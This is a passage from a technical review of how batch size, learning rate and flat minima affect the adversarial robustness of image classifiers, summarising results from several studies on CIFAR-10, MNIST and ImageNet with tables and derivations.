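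This conflicts with the flat lines that Kamath and colleagues found for C1 and ResNet-18, which also had batch normalization and a constant ratio. The amount of training may explain the difference. The normalized MNIST networks ran for ten epochs, and their learning rates summed to 6, compared with about 860 for the MNIST networks that Kamath and colleagues trained at a constant ratio. Large-batch and small-batch networks may differ more early in training than late.

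Normalization cannot explain the whole 2018 trend, because M1 has no normalization and still became easier to fool as the batch size grew. In networks that do have it, ghost batch normalization would separate batch size's effect through normalization from its other effects, but Kamath and colleagues do not mention using this method.

### Small and growing batches without normalization

In *Reducing Adversarial Vulnerability through Adaptive Training Batch Size*, Sasongko, Krisnadhi and Fanany (2021) trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes of 128, 32 and 8, using Fixup in place of batch normalization. Because a batch size of 8 took about ten times as long as 128, they also tried starting at 8 and doubling the batch during training until it reached 512. They tested an early schedule that began doubling at epoch 20 and a late one that began at epoch 60.

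| Batch size | Training time | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.005 | PGD, ε = 0.005 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 37 min | 93.2% | 60.2% | 34.4% | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 1 h 39 min | 93.3% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 6 h 1 min | 93.5% | 63.9% | 41.3% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 8, growing early | 1 h 26 min | 92.5% | 60.3% | 39.7% | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| 8, growing late | 2 h 19 min | 93.3% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 12.3% | 2.2% |

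The network trained with the smallest batch was the most robust of the three constant-batch networks, with almost the same clean accuracy. Increasing the batch size late in training kept part of the gain and took well under half the time. Sasongko and colleagues report an improvement of up to 5.73 points over a batch size of 128, but that figure comes from FGSM at ε = 0.035. Under PGD at the same ε, the two networks scored 0.44% and 0.00%. The gains of three to four points under PGD at ε = 0.005 and 0.01 are a fairer measure.

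Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 before epoch 100 at a constant learning rate cuts the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) 16-fold before the usual decay, which may be why the early schedule lost a point of clean accuracy. The researchers chose the late schedule after seeing when test accuracy stopped improving, so its results may be slightly optimistic. They fixed the random seed and reported a spread only for training times, so it is unclear how much the robust accuracies would vary between runs.

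The learning rate is also uncertain. Sasongko and colleagues say they followed the linear scaling rule, which would give 0.00625 at a batch size of 8, but their printed formula inverts the ratio and gives 1.6. A network without normalization would be unlikely to train at 1.6, so the formula is probably a misprint. If so, robust accuracy fell by seven points as the batch grew from 8 to 128 at a constant η/B, in a network without batch normalization, where neither Kamath and colleagues nor Galloway and colleagues saw a clear decline.

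In the 2018 study, most of C1's loss of robustness came at batch sizes above 256. The Fixup experiment used only small batches, so it does not test whether scaling the learning rate protects a network at batch sizes of 1,024 or 2,048.

### The comparison that is still missing

A limited literature search found no study that tunes the settings separately at each batch size, uses warmup, and then attacks the naturally trained networks with a strong white-box attack. *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (2021) comes close to meeting the last condition. It trains ResNets and a DenseNet naturally under several learning-rate schedules, with five random seeds, and tests them with 20-step PGD at ε = 1/255. But it chooses the batch size by a rule of thumb, lowering it until clean accuracy reaches a threshold, so the experiment doesn't compare batch sizes. *Uncovering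 the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares batch sizes under the linear scaling rule, but for networks trained on adversarial examples.

Such a study would need to set its limit on perturbation size carefully. At ε = 0.02, which both Yao and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the Fixup networks' accuracy to 0.4–2.2%, too low to rank them. At ε = 0.005, the same networks' accuracies differed by seven points.

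*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarial examples built in larger mini-batches are weaker. One possible reason is that averaging the loss over a batch divides each image's gradient by the batch size, and very small gradients can round to zero. Reusing the training batch size for the attack would make large-batch networks look more robust than they are.

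The result could also depend on whether settings are tuned for clean or robust accuracy. The three constant-batch Fixup networks were within 0.3 points of one another on clean images but seven points apart under PGD at ε = 0.005. Choosing settings by clean accuracy would take almost no account of that difference, while choosing them by robust accuracy on validation images would measure how robust each batch size can be made.

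## Whether flatness in the weights makes a network smooth in its inputs

An attacker changes the image but not the weights. Sharp minima therefore can't explain why large-batch networks are easier to fool unless curvature in the weights affects how the network responds to changes in the image.

Flatness in the weights need not make a model smooth in its inputs. In the least-squares example from the first section, the loss (θx − y)² has curvature 2x² in the weight and 2θ² in the input. With training inputs 1, 2 and 3, the model fits the targets y = x perfectly at θ = 1 and the targets y = 10x perfectly at θ = 10. The weight curvature averages 9.3 for both tasks because it depends only on the inputs, while the input curvature is 2 for the first task and 200 for the second. This model has only one weight. In a network with several layers, the weight gradient also depends on the weights themselves,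 which makes a link possible.

### The signal that both gradients share

Most networks begin by multiplying the input x by a weight matrix W. Let z = Wx be the result, f the network's output, and s the gradient of f with respect to z, which backpropagation computes on its way to the first layer. By the chain rule,

∇_W f = s xᵀ and ∇ₓ f = Wᵀ s.

The matrix s xᵀ has size ‖s‖ · ‖x‖. The vector Wᵀs has length at most ‖W‖ · ‖s‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Eliminating s gives

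‖∇ₓ f‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

If ‖W‖ is 2, the input has length 10 and the weight gradient has length 5, the input gradient has length at most 1.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this inequality to connect flat minima with smooth functions. They assumed a network with a single output, the loss ½(f − y)², and weights that fit every training example exactly. The Hessian of the training loss then has a simple form, because the term with the second derivatives of f is multiplied by the error f − y, which is zero. Its trace is the average of ‖∇_W f‖² over the training set, so

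average of ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) · tr(H),

where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix.

The rescaling objection does not invalidate this inequality, but the inequality depends on the size of W₁ as well as on flatness. The table uses the two-weight network θ₂ · ReLU(θ₁x) with one training input, x = 1, and θ₁θ₂ = 1.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | tr(H) | Bound on the squared input gradient | Actual value |
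|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 10,001 | 1 |

All three networks compute the same function. The bound is nearly exact for one sharp minimum and useless for the other. Ma and Ying argue that SGD does not reach such unbalanced solutions, because training barely changes the difference in size between neighbouring layers of a ReLU network. In their fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ‖W₁‖ grew from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and was 2.27 after 50,000.

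Ma and Ying include convolutional networks in their analysis, but a convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions, and the contributions of different positions to the weight gradient can cancel. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, the filter has one weight, w = 1, and the output is 5(wx₁ − wx₂). When both pixels equal 1, the gradient with respect to w is 5(x₁ − x₂) = 0, but the input gradient is (5, −5), which has length 7.1. Including the gradients of the second layer's weights raises the bound only to 1. The inequality is therefore proved for networks with a fully connected first layer, which the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2018 study do not have.

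The inequality also shows only that small weight gradients force the input gradient to be small. The 2018 explanation depends on sharp minima making networks vulnerable, which would require large weight gradients to force a large input gradient, and the inequality does not imply that.

### Input smoothness from the learning rate and batch size

Ma and Ying also asked which minima SGD can settle at. Near a minimum that fits all the training data, they replaced each update with its linear approximation and required the k-th moments of the distance from the minimum not to grow without limit. For every single weight wⱼ, this implies

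average over i of (∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ)²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏ Bᵏ⁻¹ / ηᵏ.

For k = 1 the right-hand side is 2/η, which does not depend on the batch size B. For k = 2 it is 4B/η², so a small batch also rules out minima at which a few examples have very large gradients. As k grows, the limit on the size of a gradient entry approaches √(2B/η). Raising B from 64 to 2,048 and η from 0.01 to 0.32 lowers the k = 1 limit from 200 to 6.25 but leaves √(2B/η) at 113. The stability and noise accounts of flat minima differ in the same way, since the stability account depends on η and the noise account on η/B.

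Combined with the first-layer inequality, these limits bound the input gradient at the training images. To extend the result to nearby images, Ma and Ying convert a change δ in the image into a change in the weights:

W(x + δ) = (W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²) x.

Adding δ to the image x has the same effect as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the first-layer weights W. The size of this weight change is at most ‖W‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖. For a 784-pixel image of length 10, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives δ a length of 0.88. With ‖W‖ = 2.27, the equivalent weight change has size at most 0.2. If the output hardly changes for any weight change up to that size, the attack fails.

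The theorem on robustness needs an extra assumption, because flatness at the minimum does not determine what happens 0.2 away from it. Ma and Ying assume that the size of the weight gradient at nearby weights is at most C(1 + g), where g is its size at the minimum and C is a constant. The theorem then limits how much the output can change near a training image. It does not cover cross-entropy loss, and it covers test images only with further assumptions about the data.

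The constants are also large. Summing the k = 1 limit over a million weights gives tr(H) ≤ 20 million at a learning rate of 0.1. With ‖W₁‖ = 2.27 and images of length 10, this allows an input gradient of about 1,000, so a perturbation of length 0.001 could change the output by 1. The bound is too weak to be a practical guarantee, and the theorem mainly predicts the direction of the effect.

Ma and Ying's experiments agree with that direction. They trained the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at several learning rates and batch sizes, and found that the sizes of the weight gradient and the input gradient were strongly correlated. High learning rates and small batches tended to make both smaller. The plots show slopes at training images and do not include attacks.

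Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, extended the argument to all layers. They define geometric complexity as the average of ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖² over the training set, where f is the vector of class scores before the softmax. Their theorem is

‖∇ₓ f‖² ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖² / (T₁² + … + T_l²),

where θ is the set of all weights and l is the number of layers. With d input values and k classes, layer i contributes

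Tᵢ² = (1 + ‖hᵢ‖²) / (min(d, k) · ‖Wᵢ‖² · ‖hᵢ′‖²),

where hᵢ is the signal that reaches the layer and hᵢ′ its derivative with respect to the image. For the first layer, hᵢ is the image itself, and Tᵢ² is close to ‖x‖²/‖W₁‖² apart from the factor min(d, k).

A small weight gradient gives a small input gradient only if the sum of the Tᵢ² does not shrink as fast during training. Dherin and colleagues state this condition but do not prove that training meets it. To explain why SGD would keep ‖∇_θ f‖ small, they use the penalty on the batch gradient that finite learning rates imply, which Geiping and colleagues added to full-batch training. With cross-entropy, part of this penalty is the squared gradient of each class score times the squared error of the predicted probability. The rest depends on how the gradients of different examples and classes align, and it must be small or positive for the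 argument to hold. The errors approach zero as the network fits its training data, so the penalty should constrain ‖∇_θ f‖ less late in training.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum, data augmentation or a learning-rate schedule, geometric complexity fell as the learning rate rose and as the batch size fell. Test accuracy rose in both cases, and all the networks reached zero training loss. Penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a form of flatness regularization, also lowered the complexity. But lower complexity does not necessarily mean greater robustness, because halving every class score divides the complexity by four without changing any decision on clean or attacked images.

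Zimmer and Karame go further than these two papers. They cite both for the claim that the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian with respect to the weights rises and falls with the top eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the inputs, and they support it with measurements at different learning rates. The theorems are one-sided bounds on gradients, so they do not imply that the two eigenvalues move together. In the 2018 study, the eigenvalues moved in opposite directions when the batch size grew.

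### Input curvature and the smallest fooling perturbation

Other work starts from curvature in the inputs. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took ResNet-18 networks trained on clean images and fine-tuned them on adversarial images for 10 to 20 epochs. The eigenvalues of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

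| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, FGSM overstated robustness by 38 points because the loss curved strongly along the attack's path. Afterwards, the loss was nearly linear around each image, and a one-step attack worked almost as well as a 20-step attack.

To relate curvature to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider two classes and approximate the loss around an image x by its second-order expansion. Let g be the input gradient, ν the input curvature, u the corresponding eigenvector, and c the amount by which the loss must rise for the label to flip. With cross-entropy, the label flips when the loss reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. A perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr², so r must be large enough for this to reach c. A perturbation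 along u gives a limit from the other side. The length r* of the smallest fooling perturbation therefore satisfies

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ r* ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

The table evaluates both limits for ‖g‖ = 1, |gᵀu| = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

| Input curvature ν | Lower limit on r* | Upper limit on r* |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
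| 100 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

Higher curvature thus makes an image easier to attack if its loss and gradient stay the same. The two limits are equal when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it.

Adversarial training might lower curvature as a side effect, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds

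‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss, where z is the sign of the input gradient scaled to length 1 and h is a small step. They applied it for 20 epochs to networks already trained on clean images, then attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Network and test images | Natural training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
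| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training with about a fifth as many gradient computations per step. The wide network trained with CURE still had 41.1% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 44.5% under SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients. These similar results make gradient masking unlikely, although the network could not be tested against AutoAttack, which did not exist yet.

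This is good evidence that a smoother loss around each image causes robustness, since the researchers changed the smoothness themselves. The penalty also changed clean accuracy and presumably the size of the gradients, so curvature may not account for the whole gain in robustness. The experiment tested only curvature in the inputs, and a flat minimum in the weights might not provide the same smoothness.

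### What curvature at a single point misses

The bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues rely on the second-order expansion, which can fail badly for a trained ReLU network. The class scores bend only at kinks, where a ReLU switches on or off. Suppose that the margin, the correct class's score minus its rival's, is

5 − 1,000 · ReLU(r − 0.01)

after a perturbation of size r in some direction. At r = 0 the slope and the curvature are both zero, and FGSM has no gradient to follow. The label nevertheless flips at r = 0.015. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients a finite distance apart for this reason, and they warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

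Low training loss causes a second problem, even without kinks. With two classes and a margin that falls linearly from m at a rate G as r grows, the label flips at exactly r = m/G. The table compares this distance with the one the second-order expansion of the cross-entropy loss predicts.

| Margin m | Rate G | Loss gradient | Input curvature | True distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
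| 1 | 100 | 26.9 | 1,966 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.67 | 66 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0045 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0091 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The expansion is accurate when the network is unsure. At a margin of 10 it overestimates the distance to the decision boundary 17-fold, because the loss is almost flat at the image and rises steeply only near the boundary. The fourth row is the same classifier as the second with all its scores doubled. Doubling the scores doesn't move the boundary, but it makes the input curvature 37 times lower.

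Networks trained to a loss of 0.001 have margins of about 7 on typical training images, which is one reason input curvature did not track robustness in 2018.

### Training for flat minima directly

Batch size and learning rate change many things besides flatness. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) targets flatness itself by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over w the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ).

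Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the weights w.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ along that gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to w and apply the second gradient there.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes two gradients per update and trains only on clean images. If flat minima make networks robust, SAM should improve robust accuracy without adversarial training.

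Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on a variant of ResNet-18, averaging three runs for each setting. They used a 10-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
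| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% | 3.0% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% |

SAM improved robust accuracy at every ρ without lowering clean accuracy, and larger values of ρ helped more. But the gain on CIFAR-10 shrank from 16.5 points at ε = 1/255 to 6.7 points at 2/255, and little would presumably remain at the usual benchmark limit of 8/255. Adversarial training with the smallest perturbations lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points, but its robust accuracy at 2/255 was 60 points higher than SAM's. Wei and colleagues call SAM a lightweight substitute for adversarial training for users who cannot accept any loss of clean accuracy.

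*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by some of the same researchers, repeated the comparison using AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 31.7% for SGD, 51.8% for SAM with ρ = 0.4, and 79.5% and 84.8% for the two adversarially trained networks. SAM's gain is therefore not an artefact of weak PGD attacks. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 2.5% to about 10%, compared with 28% to 33% for adversarial training.

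The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues open with a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with Adam, and the SGD network scored 11.4%. They also report one SAM result, for ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower number fits the trend across the other values of ρ better.

With ρ = 0.1, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 1/255 was 63.3%, compared with 63.4% for SGD, but accuracy under PGD at the same ε was 46.2%, compared with 37.9% for SGD. A study that relies on FGSM, as the 2018 batch-size comparison mostly did, can therefore misjudge how flatness affects robustness.

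Both papers explain the gain with the first-layer argument. For z = Wx, adversarial training changes x and so adds Wδ to z, while SAM changes W and adds δx. A network that tolerates one kind of change may also tolerate the other. They then analyse a linear classifier in a simplified setting. One feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p, and a small perturbation cannot flip its sign. Each of d other features has only a weak average μ in the direction of the label, which an attacker can cancel. If these other features all have weight 1, natural training gives the reliable feature the weight

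w* = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2μ).

Adversarial training with perturbations of size ε multiplies this weight by μ/(μ − ε), which doubles it when ε is half of μ. According to Wei and colleagues, SAM with a weight perturbation of size ε multiplies it by only about 1 + ⅔ε².

Their proof, however, uses the factor e^(−w²) where it should use e^(−w²/2d). With the correct factor, the same calculation gives 1 + ε²/(3d), so the increase is 2d times smaller. SAM still moves the classifier in the right direction, but the effect almost disappears when there are thousands of weak features. The toy model therefore cannot explain gains of 10 to 20 points in real networks.

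The SAM experiments remain the best evidence that flatness in the weights can cause robustness. They do not isolate the effect of curvature, because SAM also changes which features a network learns and how confident it is. Wei and colleagues also did not measure the curvature of their networks, though Kaur and colleagues found that SAM lowers λ₁ in other networks. None of the experiments varies the batch size, so they do not show whether SAM would restore the robustness that large-batch networks lose.

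### Why flatness gives local robustness at most

We can convert an image change into a weight change at the last layer too. The class scores are s = Wφ, where φ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute from the image. If an attack changes φ by Δ, the scores change as if the last-layer weights had changed by WΔφᵀ/‖φ‖². Flatness with respect to these weights therefore protects against small changes in the features, but it does not limit how much the features change when the image changes slightly. That depends on all the earlier layers.

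In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) began studying adversarial examples through relative flatness. This measure combines curvature with the size of the weights so that rescaling layers does not change it. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2026), they derive an exact expression for relative flatness in the penultimate layer and use it to bound how much the loss can vary as the input changes. They conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Robustness over larger distances also requires the loss to curve sharply away from the region where real data lie.

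Walter and colleagues add that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. A short calculation shows how this can happen. For a single image, the trace of the Hessian with respect to the last-layer weights is

‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. The true label does not appear in this formula. With two classes, the sum is 0.002 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, rises to 0.5 at the decision boundary, and returns to 0.002 once the network is equally confident in the wrong class. If ‖φ‖ stays the same, an attack that pushes an image far past the boundary ends in a region as flat as the one where it started.

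Flatness in the weights therefore supports a weaker claim than the 2018 explanation requires. The inequality between weight and input gradients is a theorem for networks with a fully connected first layer, and the SAM results show that training for flatness can help against very small perturbations. The reverse claim, that a sharper network must be easier to fool, has not been proved. Rescaling contradicts it, as does the Fashion-MNIST network that became both sharper and more robust as the batch grew. The correlation in the 2018 study may still reflect a common cause, such as a learning rate too low for the batch size, which can both raise weight curvature and lower robustness. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a closer connection between robustness and flatness, but it measures the flatness of the adversarial loss, which is how the loss on attacked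 images changes with the weights.

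## Batch size when the network is trained on adversarial examples

In most of the comparisons so far, networks learned from clean images and any robustness was a by-product. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on attacked images. Batch size can then affect robust accuracy in the same ways that it affects clean accuracy in natural training, by changing the noise in each update, the number of updates and how well the network generalises to new images. The results show whether large batches reduce robustness when robustness is the training goal, but they don't test the 2018 claim, which was about natural training.

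Batch size also affects the attacks made during training. Sven Gowal and his colleagues at DeepMind point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that researchers usually let the batch-normalization statistics change while the attack runs. If PGD attacks 128 images together, the network normalizes its activations at every step with the mean and variance computed from the current perturbed versions of those images. The perturbation found for one image therefore depends on the other 127. At test time the network uses stored statistics, so an attacker faces a slightly different network from the one attacked in training. Smaller batches make the statistics noisier and increase this mismatch.

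Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, by David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, the standard CIFAR-10 network finished training with a robust accuracy of 37.2%, but the weights saved at its best point scored 45.4%. Keeping the best saved weights is called early stopping, and the best batch size can depend on whether researchers use it.

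### ImageNet with batches of 512 to 8,192

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer ResNet only on attacked ImageNet images. They made these images with 30-step PGD, which could change each colour value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale and pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They trained for 110 epochs with a default batch size of 4,096, and tested with the same kind of attack using up to 2,000 steps.

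| Batch size | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 62.6% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| 1,024 | 63.1% | 53.3% | 43.1% |
| 2,048 | 62.7% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| 4,096 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| 8,192 | 61.8% | 52.1% | 41.9% |

A 16-fold change in batch size changed robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, with the best result in the middle of the range. Xie and Yuille report one value per batch size and no spread between runs, so differences this small could be chance. They also do not state whether they scaled the learning rate with the batch size. Making the network deeper had a larger effect. At a batch size of 4,096, a 638-layer ResNet reached 46.7%, 4.5 points more than the 152-layer one.

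Batch normalization mattered even more. When Xie and Yuille put clean and attacked images in the same batch, robust accuracy was 20.9%, compared with 39.2% for attacked images alone. Using separate normalization statistics for each kind raised it to 38.3%. Group normalization, which computes statistics for each image separately, gave 39.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from sharing statistics between clean and attacked images.

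Even with attacked images alone, the single-batch variances differed from the stored ones on some channels at the end of training. Training with the stored statistics for the last ten epochs raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, a gain about twice the spread between the batch sizes in the table. All five networks in the table had this correction, so the sweep may understate the effect that batch size has through normalization.

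### CIFAR-10 with a scaled learning rate

Gowal and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. For each setting they trained two networks with early stopping and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on separate validation images. They then attacked it with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted, which targets each of several wrong classes in turn.

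They say that they used the linear scaling rule, but their formula sets the learning rate to 0.1 × B/256 only for batch sizes B above 256 and keeps it at 0.1 for smaller ones. The networks in the last column of the table also trained on 500,000 extra images, which a separate classifier had labelled.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra images |
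|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 56.71% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 83.39% | 50.74% | 57.57% |
| 512 | 0.2 | 83.31% | 51.68% | 57.75% |
| 1,024 | 0.4 | 83.54% | 50.60% | 58.41% |

Without the extra images, a batch size of 512 was 0.88 points better than 128. Ten repeats of the baseline varied by about ±0.23 points, so the gain is probably real. However, the batch sizes on either side of 512 did no better than 128.

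With the extra images, robust accuracy rose with each increase in batch size, by 1.7 points in total. About half of the rise came between 128 and 256, where the learning rate η stays the same and η/B halves. The other half came between 256 and 1,024, where η/B is constant, so a change in gradient noise cannot explain it. Steadier normalization statistics are one possible explanation. Gowal and colleagues split each batch over 32 processor cores, so each core got four images at a batch size of 128 and 32 at 1,024. If each core normalized its own images, the statistics would have been very noisy at the smallest batch size.

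Hoffer and colleagues recommended longer training for large batches, but robust overfitting limits how much this can help in adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues found that, with a batch size of 128 and no extra training images, robust accuracy rose from 49.89% after 100 epochs to 50.80% after 200, then fell to 50.16% after 400, even with early stopping.

### Small batches and robust overfitting

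Stutz and colleagues tested smaller batches. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
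| 8 | 82.3% | 68.6% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 75.5% | 41.0% | 44.4% |
| 32 | 81.3% | 85.4% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| 64 | 80.9% | 88.9% | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| 128 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| 256 | 79.1% | 89.7% | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| 512 | 77.4% | 85.8% | 36.5% | 40.0% |

At the end of training, smaller batches gave more robust networks. They also fitted the adversarial training images less closely, which suggests that gradient noise regularised the network and delayed robust overfitting. With early stopping, which also limits robust overfitting, the advantage of the smallest batches disappeared, and batch sizes of 64 and 128 were best. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the batch size increased.

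The remaining drop at 256 and 512 may come from the learning rate. Stutz and colleagues changed one setting at a time from a baseline with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.05, so they presumably left the learning rate at 0.05 throughout the batch-size sweep. They also varied the learning rate at a batch size of 128. Some of those runs have the same or nearly the same ratio η/B as runs in the batch-size sweep.

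| η/B | Batch size | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust, end of training | Robust, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 32 | 0.05 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| 0.0016 | 128 | 0.2 | 80.8% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 0.0008 | 64 | 0.05 | 80.9% | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| 0.0008 | 128 | 0.1 | 80.8% | 38.1% | 45.8% |
| 0.00010 | 512 | 0.05 | 77.4% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.00008 | 128 | 0.01 | 77.2% | 36.5% | 40.3% |

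Each pair agrees to within one point, although the batch sizes differ by a factor of two to four. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 hurt the network about as much as raising the batch size to 512, as the noise account of Jastrzębski and colleagues predicts. This implies that a batch of 512 would have done much better with a higher learning rate. Gowal and colleagues' result at 512, with a doubled learning rate, is consistent with this. The comparison rests on single runs and 1,000 test images, so one point is ten images.

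### Flatness of the adversarial loss

The main question for Stutz and colleagues was whether robust networks lie at flat minima of the adversarial loss. They measured flatness by changing the weights w by a random amount ν, attacking the images again, and recording how much the loss rose:

average over ν of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, w + ν) ] − max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, w).

δ is the perturbation of the image x. The change in each layer can be at most a fixed fraction, usually half, of the length of its weight vector. A higher score means a sharper minimum. The worst-case version searches for the most harmful ν within a much smaller limit.

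As with adaptive sharpness, rescaling a layer doesn't affect the score. To check this, they doubled and halved the convolutional weights of a trained network with batch normalization, which leaves its predictions the same. The average score stayed between 1.2 and 1.4. The top Hessian eigenvalue of the clean loss was 1,990 with the original weights, 505 with doubled weights and 7,936 with halved weights, close to the factor of four that the rescaling argument predicts for each change.

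Across all the networks they trained, with many variants of adversarial training and many settings, the average score had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images, compared with 0.54 for the worst-case score. When they measured the average score on clean images instead, the correlation was only 0.27, so flatness of the ordinary training loss is a poor guide to the robustness of these networks. They computed the score mainly on test images, and its link with robustness was weaker on training images.

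Batch size is an exception to the trend. The average score was lowest at a batch size of 64 (1.14) and higher at both 8 (1.55) and 512 (1.92). The network trained with a batch size of 8 was the most robust at the end of training, but it had the second-sharpest minimum in the sweep, after the network trained with 512. Its top Hessian eigenvalue, 3,132, was also higher than the baseline's. Gradient noise therefore seems to have reduced robust overfitting without making the adversarial loss flatter.

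A correlation across methods does not show that flatness causes robustness, but one of the methods, adversarial weight perturbation, changes flatness directly. Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang proposed it in 2020, and it in effect applies sharpness-aware minimization to images that PGD has attacked. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, it reduced the average score from 1.22 to 0.35.

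| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, end of training | Robust, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 79.8% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
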